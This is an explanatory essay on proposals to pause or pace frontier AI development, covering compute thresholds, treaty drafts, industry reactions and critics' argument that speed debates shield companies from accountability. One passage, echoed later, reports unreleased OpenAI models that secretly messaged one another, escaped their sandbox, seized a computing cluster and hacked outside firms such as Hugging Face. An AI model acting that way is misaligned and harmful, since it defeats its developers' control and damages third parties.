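# AI pause proposals and the accountability of AI companies

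## Pausing, pacing and holding a company to account

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of some AI companies have called for halting or slowing development of the most capable AI systems. They argue that the technology is advancing faster than anyone can learn to control it. Critics say that arguing about speed is a mistake because it lets AI companies avoid answering for what they do. They think the law should settle who is responsible when an AI system hurts someone. Some of this disagreement is real, but some comes from loosely used terms, so this section defines the terms first.

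### The terms

A pause halts the training or development of AI systems above some level, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Training is the long computation that turns data into a model, the program that an AI product runs on. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Pacing slows the car to 50 km/h, while a pause stops it, which is what Häggström wants.

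A developer is an organisation that trains AI models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it trained the model. Examples include a bank that uses AI to screen loans and a hospital that uses it to read scans. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and courts usually decide it after the harm has happened.

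Accountability needs the most precise definition, because people use the word for almost any kind of good behaviour. It means that someone must answer to someone else for particular conduct, and faces a consequence if the answer is inadequate.

Suppose a carmaker sells a car whose brakes fail when they get hot. The company has to answer to a road-safety regulator, and in court to the drivers who crashed, for the design of the brakes and for what it did once its engineers knew about the fault. If it has no good answer, it pays for a recall, a fine, damages, or all three.

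A government could instead tell every carmaker to stop developing faster cars for six months. That order might save lives, but it wouldn't require anyone to explain the faulty brake or replace it in cars already on the road. A company could comply fully just by waiting out the six months.

Pausing and accountability can overlap. A regulator that finds a faulty brake in a car can ban sales of that model until the maker fixes it, which makes the pause a consequence for something that company did. A general pause enforced by inspections and fines also creates a kind of accountability, but only for obeying the pause.

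### From chips to the person affected

Several companies play a part in software that ranks job applications. A chipmaker sells processors to a data centre operator, and a developer uses them to train a model. A software firm builds a ranking product on top of the model, and an employer, the deployer, runs its applications through it. An applicant then gets a rejection, probably without having heard of most of these companies. People make decisions at every stage before the rejection, and lawmakers could set rules for any of those stages.

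| Link | Who makes the decisions | Rules that could attach there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chipmakers, data-centre operators | Export controls; tracking of large stocks of computing power |
| Training | The developer | A pause; a speed limit; a compute threshold, which applies once training has used more than a stated number of calculations |
| Model | The developer | Safety tests and outside audits before release |
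| Product | The developer, or a firm building on its model | Product rules on design, testing or sale |
| Deployment | The deployer | Use-based rules, triggered by a purpose such as hiring or medical care |
| Affected person | The person harmed, and a court | Liability for the harm |

A company-based rule applies to companies based on characteristics such as their size or research spending. It can then cover everything a company does, rather than only its work at one link in the supply chain. That has some appeal because a single firm often works at several links. Google, for example, designs chips, trains models and sells products that run on them.

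AI models can also cause harm while they are still being developed. Fist and Khan recount in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that in July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models found ways to message one another during training and internal testing. They broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, took control of an OpenAI computing cluster and hacked several outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. These organisations were affected, but there was no finished product or deployer, so a rule for hiring software or for AI products on sale would not have applied.

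### Four proposals, 2023 to 2026

The first widely known call for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, but the labs did not pause.

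In the same letter, the signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing system and liability for harm that AI causes. People on both sides tend to forget these requests. The best-known pause proposal therefore already included rules for several stages of AI development and use, although only the halt had a deadline.

Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among the early signatories. Mark Alfano objected in the comments that the real risk was losing control to the ultra-wealthy, including Musk, not to AI.

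The institute organised a second, much shorter statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute's site now dates the announcement to March 2026.

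This statement sets no duration, and its signatories disagreed about what to call it. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell, quoted by Hardin, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definition above, it is a pause until conditions are met, and it could become permanent.

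By 2026, some of the calls were coming from the companies' own employees. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies by name of "gambling with our lives".

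On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for slowing AI development. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises its three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

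In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He also criticized the 2023 letter, arguing that the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so nobody could have made good use of the extra time from a pause.

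Amodei (2026) published the follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. He outlined five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to research better ones. Häggström was unimpressed, and raised the figure of 50 km/h to 85 because he thought it had been too generous.

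In the November essay, Amodei holds that the size of the danger depends largely on what the builders of AI choose to do, which doesn't quite fit the way people usually describe this dispute. Critics of the pause debate start from much the same view but conclude that the law should hold those builders accountable for their choices.

### Reactions in September 2026

Most of the industry's leaders responded publicly to Amodei's first essay within days. Huamani (2026) collected their responses in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

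Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed pacing but said that it did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could be. *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman welcomed a federal framework and said that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting.

Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Over the summer Musk had suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each other's new models, arguing that they understand the technology better than officials do.

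Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. He had already proposed a standards body for frontier AI, probably funded by the industry.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but objected to a handful of organisations controlling the effort.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, and that each already faces "significant liability" for harm.

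Nvidia sells the chips at the start of the AI supply chain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that market forces were enough and that no new laws or regulations were needed.

Zuckerberg's answer complicates the division between safety advocates and accountability advocates, because he used each company's responsibility and liability as a reason not to change the pace of development. The critics also want individual companies to be responsible, but they do not assume that existing law already makes them so. Zuckerberg's argument depends on whether it does, which is a factual question about courts and statutes.

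The White House was cool towards both a slowdown and new rules. President Donald Trump posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration was concerned about the risks, but that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse". On 29 September, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported Trump's promise never to stifle the technology's growth. That day Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord that creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

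### Why speed worries people who fear catastrophe

The case for caring about speed has two parts, and neither depends on thinking well or badly of any particular company.

The first is that safety work takes time. Researchers have to test a model, work out why it misbehaved, change how they train it and test again. People outside the labs also need time to prepare. Fist and Khan argue that if AI systems take over most AI research, dangers that might have been years away could arrive much sooner, while human oversight of the research shrinks.

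How much a delay would help depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a new model can use it to find and patch flaws before attackers have anything as good. Defenders seem worse off in biology. Today's models can design working viral genomes, and nobody can patch a human population like software, so defenders would need protective equipment and other safeguards in place beforehand. Amodei thinks that if researchers spent even an extra year or two on alignment (making models act as people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

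The second part is that some harms could not be undone. The carmaker can recall its cars and compensate the injured, but no company could recall an engineered virus once it had spread, or compensate everyone for a permanent loss of human control over AI. Extinction, which Hardin lists among the dangers, would leave no one to bring a claim or pay it. Someone who takes these outcomes seriously will want a rule that applies before the harm, and may value a duty to pay afterwards mainly for any caution it encourages beforehand.

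On this view, the value of a slowdown depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve. Amodei believes progress has already begun to accelerate. Fist and Khan acknowledge that shortages of computing power or diminishing returns to research could still keep progress near its current rate, even as AI does more of the work. A delay would then improve safety less, but it would still postpone new medicines and any other benefits the models might bring.

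## Why pause proposals are addressed to developers

A complete pause proposal specifies who must stop, what they must stop doing, above what threshold, for how long, who checks compliance, and what happens to anyone who violates the pause. Most proposals leave out at least one of these. If no one checks compliance and violations carry no penalty, the pause depends on goodwill.

### Six proposals, part by part

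The signatories of the 2023 letter addressed "all AI labs". They wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable", but in the text that Daily Nous reprinted they named nobody to verify it. Independent experts would help the labs write shared safety protocols during the pause, and outside experts would audit those protocols, but the signatories asked neither group to check that training had stopped. They set the threshold at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without giving a unit of measurement. For labs that ignored the call, they proposed only a government moratorium.

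The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is vaguer still. Its 30-word demand does not specify who must comply, who would check or what penalty a violator would face. The preamble does mention that many leading AI companies have made superintelligence their goal, and in the press release Hardin accuses tech companies of pursuing dangerous technology without oversight or public consent. The vagueness of the demand probably helped the statement reach more than 71,000 signatures, since people who disagree about how to enforce a ban can all sign it.

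*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty showing how such a prohibition might work. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each state would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a new technical body would monitor training runs and data centres. Violators could lose their hardware or face sanctions, and as a last resort other states could attack the facility concerned.

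PauseAI, a campaign group, also wants a treaty. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs. An earlier version of the proposal (PauseAI, 2024) defined the limit partly by comparison with GPT-4. The version of 4 February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025) replaced that comparison with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The group lists many ways to detect a forbidden run, including energy monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers, but no penalty for carrying one out.

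Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March. A House version followed on 24 June, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release, measures against job losses, and a local right to reject new data centres.

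Amodei's November 2026 principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh 2026, *AI*). A company would have to wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. It also could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei is asking Congress for these rules shortly before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Stanton thinks the change in control could break the deadlock over AI legislation (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

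| Proposal | Who must act | What they must stop | Above what threshold | How long | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | "All AI labs"; failing that, governments | Training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | At least 6 months | *Empty* | *Empty* |
| 2025 statement | *Empty* | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence itself | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | *Empty* | *Empty* |
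| MIRI draft treaty | States | Large training runs; some research | 10²⁴ operations (approval needed from 10²²) | Until superintelligence can be safe, possibly decades | A technical body; US and Chinese inspectors | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort |
| PauseAI | States, by treaty | Training general AI systems | 10²⁵ operations, 10¹² parameters or 86% on MMLU | Until safe and under democratic control, possibly forever | An international agency | *Empty* |
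| Data-centre bill | Builders of AI data centres (implied) | Construction and upgrades | AI work "at scale", or 20 megawatts plus high-density racks or liquid cooling | Until new laws meet the conditions and end the freeze | The Energy Secretary | Possible loss of future permits |
| Amodei's principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Using a new model to improve the next; training or deploying without matching safety | "Significantly more capable" models; set capability levels | 60 to 90 days per model; until safety catches up | Government or licensed testers; embedded evaluators | A block on training or release |

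The last column has the least detail. Only the MIRI team set out a full range of penalties. The data-centre bill would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, but the only consequence it states for a company that kept building is trouble getting its next permit.

Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is weaker than the one its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants from Congress. It lasts 14 days rather than 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked this gap to investors' pressure to keep releasing models. Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. Amodei says the period may get longer, but Parekh reports that he describes the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic decides all six parts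 itself and can change any of them.

### Why developers are the usual choice

Pause proposals are addressed to developers partly because legal rules have to apply to a person or an organisation. A court can't fine a technology or order it to slow down. Even under MIRI's treaty, which states would sign, the organisation training a model would have to report its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Each state would also need an agency to enforce the research restrictions at home.

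There are also very few developers at the frontier. Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops on frontier AI rules in 2023, noted that the most compute-intensive models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A rule that applies only to training runs of that size spares smaller developers. (Microsoft and OpenAI staff gave the workshops technical advice, and Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board at the time, but the point about cost doesn't depend on their good faith.) By 2025, according to an estimate that MIRI cites, only about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that regulators could concentrate on a few companies they already knew, which would also be best able to bear the burden.

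These companies are easier to monitor because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that tracks the output of this supply chain can work out where a very large training run could take place. It can't track software the same way, because anyone can copy it.

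Finally, a ban on the whole technology would stop many people who pose no danger. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The data-centre bill makes no such exemption and covers sites that run existing models as well as sites that train new ones, so it would freeze even a large data centre meant only for translation software. Its sponsors may not see this as a defect, since many of their conditions concern electricity bills, the climate and wages, which a translation data centre affects just as much.

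Proposals addressed to developers can bind them more or less firmly. *Coordinated Pausing*, a plan in which dangerous test results trigger a pause, has four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree with one another to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all of the companies pause if any model fails. The fourth and strictest is a legal duty to test and pause. Antitrust law is a particular obstacle for the middle two versions, because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A legal duty should avoid that problem, since the companies would be obeying a statute rather than making a deal.

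### Banning the technology, or binding states

Unlike a rule for today's leading companies, a ban on superintelligence covers everyone, including a military laboratory or a company that doesn't exist yet. It also doesn't go out of date when training methods change. But nobody can check compliance in time, because an inspector can't tell whether a half-trained model will outperform all humans. Once it does, the ban has already failed. People who try to turn the ban into law therefore replace "superintelligence" with something they can measure earlier, usually computation.

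*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft moratorium that borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), chips would report how much computation they perform to their owner and to an international agency. The agency would agree on limits with its member states, which would make them law, and could lower them as algorithms improve. The same cap would apply to companies, universities and armies, which is fairer than a list of named firms and harder to evade by operating under a new name. But a cautiously low cap also affects small groups. MIRI's treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about what a well-funded university lab has, to move into a monitored facility.

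The case for binding states rests on competition between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A treaty can restrain these foreign competitors, which a rule that binds only American developers can't, and it can also cover governments' own projects.

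The proposal has serious drawbacks, many of which Scher and colleagues list themselves. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the arrangement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist. Their treaty's top council would act only by unanimous consent, so either the United States or China could block a decision. PauseAI wants a process that is "impervious to vetoes by any single country" but also calls the involvement of both powers crucial, and these goals seem hard to reconcile.

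The AI Futures Project's main plan puts international coordination first, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good in practice. Another reason to want domestic law is that, under a treaty, states answer to other states. If a laboratory in one country broke the treaty's limit and its model injured someone, the treaty would give the other governments a remedy but do little for the injured person.

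### How a compute threshold works

Most proposals that include a number use it to measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can estimate the total for a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip performs per second, and the run's length in seconds.

An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps half that in practice. For a cluster of 10,000 running for two million seconds, or about 23 days, the sum is:

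10,000 chips × (5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) × 2,000,000 seconds = 10²⁵ operations

The rule then compares this estimate with a fixed limit. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out the main advantage, that developers can make the estimate before training starts. A government can therefore intervene before a dangerous model exists, which it can't do with a test that needs a finished model.

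Rules based on a compute limit differ widely in what they require above it. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on returning to office, required companies to report to the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴, also exceeds that limit. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another from scratch at that scale.

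By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s, the treaty's limit, would need about four years of nonstop running to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a university lab could hardly carry out a banned run in secret. But they would reach 10²², the level at which a run needs approval, in about two weeks, so inspectors would depend heavily on honest reporting and whistleblowers for runs below the banned level.

### Why the threshold is weakening

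Computation matters only as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for the risk. Both proxies are becoming less reliable.

Better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same computation, so a fixed computation threshold misses a growing number of capable models. As computation becomes cheaper, the threshold can also start to cover small firms, although it was meant for the largest ones. California's legislators faced both problems while drafting SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The May 2024 version had a computation threshold but also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, which would have included newer models that needed less computation. In the final version, legislators dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which protected small firms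 but left those efficient models uncovered.

The single large training run also matters less than it did. Caputo says companies began to improve results by letting models "reason", or compute for longer while working on an answer. That computation happens when someone uses the model, so a rule that counts operations during training may miss it. Regulators could try to count it as "cumulative compute" under the AI Act, but Caputo thinks this would stretch the phrase quite far. If pretraining stops being the bottleneck, he expects many more companies to reach the frontier, and regulators would no longer have a short list of firms to watch.

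In early 2025, after leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs, Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits. That now looks doubtful, because pretraining was the step that Anthropic postponed in November 2026, and Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in the essay that Constantin quotes. But a threshold still becomes less accurate as a growing share of capability comes from other sources, even if pretraining keeps working.

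Developers facing strict duties at 10²⁵ operations would also have a strong incentive to undercount. Toner and Fist compare the threshold to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

Supporters of compute limits have proposed fixes for these problems. MIRI's draft treaty sets a lower cap of 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training of an existing model. Developers teach models much of their reasoning at this stage. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, faster AI chips and ways to spread a training run over many locations. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of better training algorithms and, if necessary,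 limiting progress in chips.

These repairs follow fairly directly from the premise that a hidden breakthrough could be fatal, but they undo much of what made compute thresholds attractive. A rule that at first applied to a few very rich companies would now cover any researcher with a good idea about efficiency, and a regulator would have to judge ideas rather than count chips.

Most of the 2026 proposals measure capability directly instead. AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs "above a specified capability level" arrive in a given jurisdiction, and Amodei's speed limit applies to models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. Capability is much closer to what people are worried about, but measuring it brings back the problem of timing, because testers often need a trained model before they can measure what it can do. Companies and regulators will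 also argue over what counts as "significantly" more capable, which they could not do with a threshold of 10²⁵.

### Who must stop and who must answer

Pause proposals name developers for practical reasons. There are few developers, they are rich, and their chips are easy to find. These reasons apply whether or not a particular developer has done anything wrong. Under the shared-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, a careful company would have to pause because a competitor's model had failed a test.

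Obeying a pause also does not settle a company's other liabilities. Suppose a developer halts all training on the day a treaty comes into force. The next morning, a hospital's chatbot, which runs on a model the developer released a year earlier, recommends a fatal dose of a drug. The developer has complied fully with the treaty, but a court would still have to decide, without help from the treaty, whether the developer, the firm that built the chatbot or the hospital should pay. Toner and Fist make a related point about rules for frontier developers in general. Harms such as discrimination and disinformation do not come mainly from the most advanced models, they argue, so lawmakers who looked only at the frontier would neglect them.

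In the data-centre bill, Sanders blames tech executives, but the section with legal force applies to buildings. The findings list Musk, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos with their net worth, and in the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* he objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" reshape the economy. The freeze would cost these men money, but it would not make any of them answer for a decision. Sanders does use the freeze as leverage to get other rules for AI companies. It would last until Congress had passed them, but they need not include liability for harm.

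The 2023 letter called for liability and an auditing system, and the signatories wanted work on both to go on "in parallel" with the pause. But its only words on liability are "liability for AI-caused harm". The letter specifies who must pause, but not whether the developer, the deployer or someone else should pay for harm, or for what kind of conduct. Cecil Burrow, a commenter at Daily Nous, guessed that building everything on the signatories' list would take six years rather than six months.

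PauseAI would hold the creators of a model liable for crimes that other people commit with it. It lists this under measures that "effectively slow down" AI, next to a ban on training with copyrighted material, so the liability is partly a way to slow development.

Amodei separates a speed limit on AI development, which would bind every frontier company, however careful, from liability for damages, which would depend on what each company had done. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, and that complying with new AI rules should not protect them from liability. He also rejects the view that liability alone could make AI safe. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees on both points and thinks that liability on its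 own gives companies the wrong incentives.

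## The argument that debating speed lets companies off

Amodei asks for both a speed limit and liability. Many critics of the AI industry think that talking about a speed limit makes liability less likely. They began saying so within days of the 2023 letter, and their argument has since changed, mostly because the people calling for a slowdown have changed.

### The first replies, in 2023

The first footnote of the 2023 letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March, nine days after the date on the letter, the four published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the DAIR Institute, a research group that Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying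 automated systems".

They had three kinds of harm in mind, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic media reproduces old forms of oppression and makes it harder to know what is true. A small number of people gain a great deal of power. None of these harms requires a model more powerful than GPT-4, the only kind the pause would have stopped.

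Gebru and her co-authors also disliked how the letter described AI. It portrayed labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", as though nobody had chosen to race. They replied that the race was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", and rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run". According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the output. But they agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021.

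The ethicists who criticized the "AI Pause" letter wanted new regulation instead of a pause. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quotes their demands that companies disclose their training data and model designs, and that builders be "accountable for the outputs produced by their products". Those rules would have applied to models already on sale.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023). They paired three dangers from the letter with versions that were already hurting people. The signatories feared floods of propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41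 of them. The signatories also feared that AI would take every job, while companies were already training image generators on artists' work without paying for it. In response to the letter's fear of a future loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to security flaws in existing chatbots, which hackers could use to steal personal data or shut down systems.

A pause would fix none of these problems, since it leaves deployed models as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application. They also thought the letter would help the companies, because exaggerating the power of AI is good advertising and fear of misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had already cited the risk of misuse to explain why it published so little about GPT-4.

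They expected new risks to come mainly from the thousands of apps that firms were building on top of models, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models inside OpenAI. Their point about deployed models still holds, and they were right to expect security problems.

### From campaigners to chief executives

By September 2026 the heads of the AI companies were themselves calling for slower progress, and critics began to pay more attention to their motives. Four days after Amodei's first essay, Barrett (2026) complained in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that Altman and Amodei talk about an existential threat while suggesting that they are "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger", which Barrett considers misdirection.

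Geoff Mulgan, a British professor of public policy and former government adviser, had already described the supposed method in detail. To raise money, Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, argues, AI companies have to tell investors that their technology will transform the world. But if it will, hardly anyone would want private companies to be in charge of it. Mulgan claims that the industry deals with this contradiction in seven ways:

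- It distracts people with low-impact projects, such as university ethics centres.
- It amplifies talk of existential risk, which fills the news and crowds out subjects like facial recognition and copyright.
- It mystifies AI as something close to magic.
- It feints, by asking for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private.
- It co-opts governments by getting its own people into key positions.
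- It threatens to take investment elsewhere.
- It blocks any new institution that could challenge it.

Mulgan's complaint extends beyond pause proposals to any discussion of risk that never produces a public body with real power. Mulgan calls testing frontier models important work, and would let companies check one another's models if a public authority backed the arrangement.

Gebru spoke out again after Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her argument that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable the systems are. She thinks the CEOs lobby for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws", and calls the result regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to suit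 itself.

In a podcast interview published on 5 November, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru described what she takes to be the hidden message of warnings about AI's dangers, which is that the machine will bring utopia if the good people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She suspected that companies had been making the warnings louder ahead of their stock market listings, and were now using the danger as an excuse not to list. Anthropic listed later that month. Her theory about the companies' motives is hard to test, because the same warnings count as advertising if a company lists and as an excuse if it doesn't.

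### The argument in steps

None of these critics sets out the whole argument in order, and probably none of them would accept every part of it. Put together, it looks roughly like this:

1. AI harms people through decisions that people and companies make.
2. People who call for a pause or a slowdown describe the danger as coming from the technology and its speed, and mostly from systems that do not exist yet.
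3. When the debate runs on those terms, the public blames machines for harm instead of the people who built or used them.
4. The public and lawmakers also pay more attention to future harm and less to present harm.
5. Companies use the debate to gain control of their own regulation.
6. Existing law would make companies answer for the harm they cause, if someone enforced it.

*Conclusion:* Debating the speed of AI lets companies escape accountability, so lawmakers should drop the subject and enforce the law against companies.

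Critics often make the four factual claims in steps 3 to 6 together, but each could be true while the other three are false.

Mathias Biilmann, who runs the web-hosting company Netlify, accepts the claim about blame but not the one about control. In *Natural pacing through human accountability* (Biilmann, 2026), he objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack as "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". If Netlify's staff launched an attack on a competitor, even by accident, he would not expect to get away with blaming the company's servers. He wants headlines to say that OpenAI carried out the attack. But he thinks the executives' fears are sincere, and that it is disingenuous to dismiss them as a ploy for regulatory capture.

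Debate about future AI risks can draw attention away from present harms without drawing blame away from companies. In a resignation statement about a possible future catastrophe, Coxon accused two companies by name. Someone who agreed with every word might hold Amodei personally responsible for the risk of extinction and never think about the software that rejects people's job applications.

The claim about control concerns who writes the rules, so it could be true even if the public blamed the right people for the right harms. Scott (2026) makes this claim in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* without accusing anyone of lying. He argues that if the government manages the pace of frontier AI, the few companies that build it could become indispensable to defining the dangers and drafting the restrictions.

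Mulgan supports the same claim with figures on lobbying. Around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and Mulgan puts the industry's federal lobbying budget at over $40 million for the first half of 2026. These figures are good evidence that the companies want influence, but much weaker evidence that they get it by talking about catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates for years while playing down the dangers of their products.

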